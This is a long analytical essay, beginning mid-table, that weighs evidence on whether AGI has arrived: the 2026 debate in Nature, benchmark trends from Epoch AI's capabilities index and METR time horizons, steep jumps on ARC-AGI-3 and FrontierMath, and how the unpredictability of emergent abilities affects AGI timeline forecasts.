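| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

More than half of GPT-4's points came from general knowledge and from reading and writing. It scored none for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines. "Sparks" described GPT-4 much more favourably.

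GPT-5 gained 30 points, but the gain does not isolate the effect of scale. Ten of the points came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do in these tests. Changes in post-training may account for some of the others. The three abilities that did not improve were storing memories, retrieving them and speed. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape mentally, and on working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback after each attempt.

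Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps by using a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. For example, a programmer can put an entire codebase into the prompt so that the model appears to remember it. This takes a lot of computation and fails on work that accumulates over weeks. A search tool can also compensate for unreliable recall. People rely on notes and reference books too, but they also get better at a job by doing it, and giving a model a stored transcript does not guarantee that it will improve.

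The profile also has limits. People grade the systems by hand, so totals could vary between graders, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would also be reasonable. They scored only these two models, but others can apply the framework to newer systems because it specifies tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The first is ordinary conversation, as in a Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The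 third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four researchers hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would rule out general intelligence in nearly all humans.

They judge machines by the same standards as people. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a body or independent goals. Humans have false memories, Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent.

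Chen and colleagues are right that perfection and mastery of every field are unreasonable demands, since no person meets them. But the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Someone who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly remember a new colleague's name a week later, because people who have one ability normally have the other. GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage show that this inference fails for machines. The Turing test is even weaker evidence. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans, so the test must be measuring something other than general ability.

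Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is a fair reply, but it does not address the separate problem that a model may stop learning once its training ends and eventually fall behind, as would a chess master who forgot every new game overnight.

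In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could produce the right answers without any intelligence. Good answers therefore don't logically guarantee intelligence, and how a system produces them is relevant evidence. But tests can rule out a look-up table in practice. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a model that reliably added such numbers would need a method for calculating the sums.

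Part of the disagreement is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An oracle might have general intelligence, but it would not be one of the "highly autonomous systems" that OpenAI's charter calls AGI. Another commenter on Daily Nous notes that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then call it human-centred bias to demand tasks that involve a body.

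Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this meaning with success on benchmarks, which developers can train for. They cite medical models that keep answering correctly when key information is missing, but become unreliable when the questions change slightly. The first result suggests the models were not using the information a doctor would need.

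The reply also describes a comparison of how people and language models judge news sources. They often agreed, but people were more cautious when evidence was thin or conflicting, while models tended to answer confidently even when the prompt pointed out the uncertainty. This difference is useful evidence, but it undermines the reply's claim that similar behaviour reveals nothing about the underlying process, since the researchers found it by changing the evidence and observing behaviour. The reply also appeals to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but their formula counts only how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever its mechanism.

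The economic evidence in the reply is less persuasive. It includes task analyses from 2023, which predate current systems, and an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. An economy can be slow to adopt a capable system, so a small effect on productivity is poor evidence about intelligence, though it is more relevant to whether AI is close to doing most paid work.

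In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, his post mentioned the number of Nvidia chips used to train the model and another 400,000 that would follow. He didn't define AGI or include any test results in the post. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had made a similar declaration earlier in the year. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but nobody can check it without a definition of AGI.

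OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company was moving into the "AGI era", whether people placed its start at this model, the last one or the next one. That wording does not commit him to any threshold. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus criticises Huang for offering neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus proposes a ten-point definition and says that Astra meets only one or two points. His definition is more specific than Brockman's statement, although Marcus both wrote the criteria and judged the result.

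OpenAI's figures for Astra also leave the question open. The company reported very high scores on research-level mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, perfect scores in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, which includes such puzzles, would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%. OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer, is more relevant to the economic definition. Astra completed only 72.6% of its tasks, taking about 40 minutes on each.

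None of these claims that AGI has arrived depends on whether abilities emerged suddenly. Chen and colleagues base their argument on the level of ability that models have reached, so their argument would be the same if every ability had improved gradually.

### Tests that could change minds

Researchers could test transfer by teaching models and well-educated adults the same invented systems, such as a small language, a set of accounting rules and a board game. They would first check that both groups had learned the rules in familiar settings, then ask them to use those rules in very different ones. Bonial and colleagues recommend this separation between learning a definition and transferring it, along with publishing how the questions were made and checking for overlap with training data. Marcus and Bonial should concede part of their argument if models' scores fell no more than people's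 across many such systems. Chen and colleagues should reconsider theirs if models matched people on the familiar questions but scored far lower on the new ones.

Retention needs a separate test, because a model can do well on transfer while all the instructions are still in its prompt. A system could learn a procedure in one week, work on unrelated tasks for a month, and then have to adapt the procedure to a new problem without being given the old conversation again. Examiners could let the system keep its own notes, as people do, but would have to check whether it had become better at the work or had only looked up old instructions. Success would remove the largest gap in the GPT-5 profile. Repeated failure would seriously weaken the claim that current systems match the general competence of an adult.

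Testing Krakauer and colleagues' doubts would require an experiment on the model's internal workings. Researchers would look for a mechanism that several distant tasks share, disable it, and see whether performance on all of them fell while other abilities stayed intact. They would then check whether a short instruction could adapt the same mechanism to a new task. If such mechanisms were common, it would be hard to keep describing language models as collections of separate capabilities. If distant tasks nearly always relied on different mechanisms, the case for emergent intelligence would be weaker.

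To test whether scale itself adds generality, researchers could give the transfer test to models of different sizes with the same kind of post-training. Suppose that a small model scores 50% on familiar problems and 20% on altered ones. These invented results show two ways in which a larger model might improve:

| Possible result for the larger model | Familiar problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
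| Transfer improves | 80% | 75% |
| The gap remains | 80% | 50% |

The first result would support the premise that abilities which appear with scale add up to generality. In the second, the larger model does better on both familiar and altered problems, but the gap between the two scores is as large as before. The familiar problems should be hard enough that even the largest model scores well below 100%. Otherwise, the gap could close only because the score on familiar problems had no room left to rise. Researchers should also compare the models on a continuous metric, since an all-or-nothing metric could widen or narrow the gap even if the models' ability to transfer had not changed.

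## The record of the strongest systems: steady growth or jumps

To test whether scale alone adds generality, researchers need models of several sizes trained in the same way. No such series is public for the strongest systems. Each release brings a new model, new post-training and often new tools, and outsiders see only scores and dates. These can still show whether progress has come in jumps. Two long series cover the years since 2023: an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and the "time horizons" that the evaluation organisation METR measures. Both have risen fairly steadily, with a change of pace in 2024, while scores on single benchmarks have changed much more abruptly.

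### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to 100% to be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is, so models that took only one of the two can be placed on the same scale.

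Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope, α, determines how fast scores rise around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 2.8/α capability points. That is 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The calculation estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute.

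The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

### The change of pace in 2024

These are some of the models that set a record on the index when they came out, from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026:

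| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4, then by almost 13 in the next six months. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, produced the larger rise. Eleven more models set records between then and June 2026, and none added more than 3.2 points. Epoch fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the reasoning models and one of 6 points a year to the non-reasoning models. In September 2024, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

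The frontier therefore jumped once, by a modest amount, and has since grown steadily at a faster rate. The date and size of the change depend on the method. Epoch AI earlier placed the acceleration in April 2024, before any reasoning model was out, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The two dates need not conflict, because fitting two lines that must meet tends to place the bend too early if the real change was a sudden step. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work behind the index, also allows that a real acceleration might be continuous, with no single breakpoint.

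Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted later data. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not targeted such conditions. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily reward correct ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

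A second change of pace may be under way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes a November 2026 METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Anthropic's model Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

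Epoch's table of public models only partly supports the acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic released nothing better before the data end on 1 September, and including those months lowers the later rate to 17. Over periods this short, the rate depends heavily on the end date chosen. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check the argument based on internal models.

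### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software work. METR has people do them to find out how long they take, and runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time t:

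$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β shows how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. More recent models have doubled it about every four months, or increased it about eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The index gives nearly the same rate. It rises 14 points a year, and 5 points correspond to one doubling, so a doubling takes 4.3 months.

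Some tenfold increases in the horizon are easier to achieve than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. If a model improves steadily, its horizon will therefore rise quickly through that range and seem to jump. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's horizon was already past two hours in August 2025, so this effect cannot explain the growth since then.

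The longest readings have a different problem, and in May 2026 METR warned that those above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. A horizon is easy to estimate when a model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. When the model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on the few very long tasks that are left. If it depended on ten such tasks, passing six instead of five would raise the horizon by more than 60%, given a typical value of β. A sudden jump at the top of METR's chart could therefore easily be due to chance, and a real jump could go unnoticed.

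METR's remedy is to add harder tasks. Its November 2026 update includes some that would take people far longer, and more open-ended work, Newsroom America reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Growth is still exponential on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

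### Steep climbs on single tests

Scores on some benchmarks look much more like the jumps of 2022. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by acting, and the score depends on both whether it succeeds and how few actions it takes. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, a figure the foundation corrected in April. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the same standard conditions.

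On Epoch's curve for the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 28 index points, or two years at the recent rate. The same rise on ARC-AGI-3 took six months. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". The rise may be steep partly because performance on each game is close to all or nothing, even though the scoring rule allows for degrees. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games but waste many actions on them. Instead, it found that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

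Astra's widely quoted score of 99.9% comes from a different harness, the software that passes each new screen of a test to the model and sends back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The choice of harness matters more than how long the model reasons. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

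TNW also corrects its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that two harness settings, retaining the reasoning and condensing the history, tripled the company's results without a new model.

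Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose almost as steeply, but the problems changed along the way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original set, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model.

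The scores of 38% and 98% therefore come from two different tests. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the original 50. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, scored 48% on the old set and about 76% on the new one, according to the newsletter abvx. Repairing the test accounted for a large part of the apparent jump, though Astra still did much better than the leaders in June.

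OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring the old Tier 4, which may have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20.

The score is already back near zero on the next test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A model can score close to 100% on one mathematics test and close to 0% on another. Designers keep writing tests that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is of no use to them. There will therefore always be some benchmark on which scores are about to climb.

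### How ten jumps make a straight line

An index can rise smoothly even when scores on single tests jump. Suppose there are ten tasks and a series of models whose capability rises from level 0 to level 10. A model scores 5% on a task if its level is below the task's threshold, and 95% if it is at or above it. In the first case, there is one threshold at each level from 1 to 10. In the second, five tasks share a threshold at level 6, and the others have thresholds at levels 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10.

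| Capability level | Average, thresholds spread out | Average, five thresholds together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 41% | 32% |
| 6 | 59% | 77% |
| 8 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |

When the thresholds are spread out, the average rises 9 points at each level, even though no task improves gradually. When five of the thresholds fall at level 6, the average jumps 45 points there. Ten tasks that each improved slowly could produce the same straight line as the first case, so a smooth average shows that the abilities did not all arrive at once, but not how any one of them developed.

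The ECI is more complicated than an average, but the same reasoning applies. Its steady growth since late 2024 is evidence against many abilities having appeared at once, and the hopeful or alarming version of the argument about AGI depends most on such a jump. The exception is the arrival of reasoning models, when results on several kinds of test improved within months.

### Why the record cannot isolate scale

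That exception is also a poor example of emergence in the 2022 sense, because scale was not the only thing that changed. According to Epoch, within the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, and models began to produce reasoning tokens and use more computation when answering. Any of these changes could have raised a model's scores even if it was no larger than its predecessor.

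Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model's score can change greatly without further training. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 35.2% with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% at maximum effort. A plot of scores against model size could therefore show a jump at one reasoning setting and no jump at another.

Plotting scores against training compute instead of release date would not remove these other changes, and developers mostly do not publish the compute for closed models. The record can show how fast the best available systems are improving, which is what matters for when AGI might arrive, but it cannot show whether larger models gain abilities suddenly.

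### Half the time, or four times in five

A model that succeeds half the time is a long way from one that can work unsupervised. METR also reports an 80% horizon, and it is much shorter. For GPT-5, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Putting both numbers into METR's curve gives a β of about 0.81, from which the success rate at other lengths follows:

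| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the recent pace. A 95% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about 21 months. These lags are rough, and the ratio may change, but they show that growth in the 50% horizon is, by itself, weak evidence that systems can work dependably.

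How much the gap matters depends on how easily someone can tell success from failure. If a program can check the result, as with machine-checked mathematical proofs, a user can run the model three times and raise a 50% chance of success to 88%, provided the attempts fail independently. But an expert may take as long to spot a flawed research plan or legal opinion as to write a good one. A 50% success rate is therefore much less useful in most jobs than in programming tests.

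Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of the real research tasks its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and models can improve on tests before they improve at messier work. But under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, these results matter more than a perfect score on a puzzle game.

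ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own benchmark. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it meets the efficiency standard on these games. ARC Prize is still "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so mastering them does not show that a system can handle the open-ended problems of the real world.

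### What a break in the trend would look like

If Epoch's trend continues, the record score on 1 January 2027 should be about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. One model above 176 could be luck or a measurement error, since about one in twenty should land there even if nothing has changed. Two or three in a row would be hard to explain that way and would suggest a jump. If the best public model on that date were still below 166, progress would probably have slowed.

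The break in 2024 shows why one model is not enough. In retrospect, Epoch's interval for the older trend reached almost 138 in September of that year, so o1-mini's score of 136.6 was high but within the range. Only o1, three months later, was clearly above it, scoring 142.7 against an upper limit of 139. Such comparisons also require a single edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a change to a new statistical method in November 2026.

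To bear on AGI, a break in the trend would have to be broad as well as large. Scores would have to rise together on unrelated tests, including WeirdML and METR's judgement tasks, where progress has lagged, and the harness would have to stay the same. To count as emergence with scale, the break would also have to appear when the developer changed only the size of the training run and kept post-training and the reasoning budget fixed.

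## If emergence is real: what follows for timelines and warning

Suppose that language models do gain important abilities in sudden jumps, and that nobody can tell at what scale the next jump will come. AGI could then be one jump away or many, so it isn't obvious that we should expect AGI sooner. The effect on warning is more direct, because people cannot easily prepare for an ability they don't expect.

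### A threshold at an unknown distance

Imagine that AGI appears as soon as training compute reaches M times the amount in today's largest training run, and that this amount grows fivefold a year. AGI then arrives after

$$t = \frac{\log_{10} M}{\log_{10} 5}$$

years. If M is exactly 1,000, the wait is 4.3 years, and anyone who knows the threshold can mark the date in advance.

Now suppose that nobody knows M, and a forecaster believes only that it lies between 1 and 1,000,000, with every tenfold interval in that range equally likely. A threshold between 1 and 10 times today's compute is then as likely as one between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times. Compute grows by about 0.7 of a power of ten each year, so the chance that AGI has arrived rises by nearly 12 percentage points a year.

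| Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived, M = 1,000 | Chance that AGI has arrived, M unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 47% |
| 6 | 100% | 70% |
| 8 | 100% | 93% |

The median is 4.3 years in both cases, because half of the unknown range lies below 1,000. But the forecaster who doesn't know the threshold has to allow for a 23% chance of AGI within two years and a 30% chance that it takes more than six. Better prediction methods would narrow the forecast at both ends. A forecaster who could establish that M lay between 100 and 10,000 would expect AGI in 2.9 to 5.7 years, again with a median of 4.3.

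Unpredictability alone widens the range of plausible dates for AGI but does not move the central estimate earlier. People who infer from sudden jumps that AGI is probably near need another reason to think that the threshold for AGI is low or that developers will reach it quickly.

The calculation assumes that training compute alone determines when AGI arrives. Developers also change their data, algorithms and post-training, and some part of AGI may not come from more compute. A forecaster who gave that possibility a 20% chance, and changed nothing else, would have a median of 5.4 years.

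### Premises that would bring the median forward

Several additional premises could shorten the wait, and other plausible ones would lengthen it. Each row below changes one thing in the calculation that assumes an unknown threshold.

| Change | Median wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 years |
| The threshold is at most 10,000 times today's compute | 2.9 years |
| Better algorithms triple the effect of each year's compute | 2.6 years |
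| All progress runs 1.7 times as fast | 2.5 years |
| Compute grows threefold a year instead of fivefold | 6.3 years |
| Any one of three separate breakthroughs is enough | 1.8 years |
| AGI needs all three breakthroughs | 6.8 years |

The record of emergence gives little reason to believe in a low threshold. Most of the jumps in the 2022 plots came between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but developers had trained few models with more compute than that, so abilities with higher thresholds could not have appeared. Past jumps therefore don't show how far away the remaining thresholds are.

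Faster growth in compute would help, but forecasters who expect AGI soon don't count on it. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow. Better algorithms are more likely to help. Many forecasters therefore use effective compute, which treats an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result as a doubling of compute.

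The premise that most influences recent forecasts is that AI is speeding up AI research. In its investigation of Anthropic, described earlier, METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they convert this into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A speedup of that size would shorten timelines whether or not any ability emerges suddenly. But the estimate is uncertain, and applying it to every part of the calculation is generous, because faster software research doesn't speed up data centre construction by the same amount.

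The last two rows, which concern generality, assume that each breakthrough has its own unknown threshold, independent of the others. A single broad ability, such as learning from experience as people do, might supply most of what present systems lack. If any of several routes could lead to that ability, unpredictability would bring the median forward. But the cognitive definition of AGI requires all ten of its abilities, so AGI would arrive only with the last of them, and it is likely to come later the more separate jumps it requires.

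### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is a much fuller version of the threshold calculation. It uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require, usually meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An older model by Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the Direct Approach's median arrival year as 2036, with a 70% chance by 2050. Those figures extrapolate historical trends and aren't the considered view of Epoch's staff.

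The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates trends in what AI can do and how useful it is. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, an Automated Coder, is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group treats as AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

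In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right).$$

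Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder in about May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 in the spring, but a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.1 instead of 2 would move the date to about October 2029. Forecasts from uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people estimated the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

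By 10 November 2026 the group's timelines had become much shorter. The biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. All its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues also used several simple extrapolations, including one of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and most pointed to the second half of 2027 or mid-2028.

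The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events). Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median arrival dates are calculated on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. They would be later if they included the possibility that it doesn't.

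| Forecast | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, as better than top professionals | 2047 |
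| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as better than top professionals | 2050 |

Definitions explain only part of the 20-year gap. An AI could automate AI research and still do badly in other occupations, but the AI Futures Project expects such an AI would soon help build one that does everything else. The survey also came before METR's report.

None of these forecasts bases an early date on abilities emerging at unpredictable scales. The closest is a setting in the AI Futures Project's model for how the difficulty of coding tasks varies. With one choice, AI automates most tasks early but takes much longer to automate the hardest few, and with another it automates them nearly "all at once". This can make automation abrupt, but the modellers choose the setting so that the results fit current uplift and its growth. The survey's panelists could take emergence into account,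 but the medians don't show how much weight they gave it.

Critics dispute both the evidence for the group's November forecasts and their timing. Naam, who found slower progress in OpenAI's internal data, also cites Google's and argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He adds that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the date a lot.

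### What the misses reveal

Most forecasters have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by several groups, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

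The largest forecasting error was in pure mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

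If forecasters mostly underestimate progress, that is a reason to expect advances sooner, but it is poor evidence for emergence. Todd attributes his own underestimates to two mistakes about gradual trends, which a forecaster can make even if no ability arrives suddenly. In early 2025 he doubted that the previous year's faster progress would last, so he predicted a rate between the old and new ones. He also overlooked that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

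While some forecasters were too cautious, others expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd says company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

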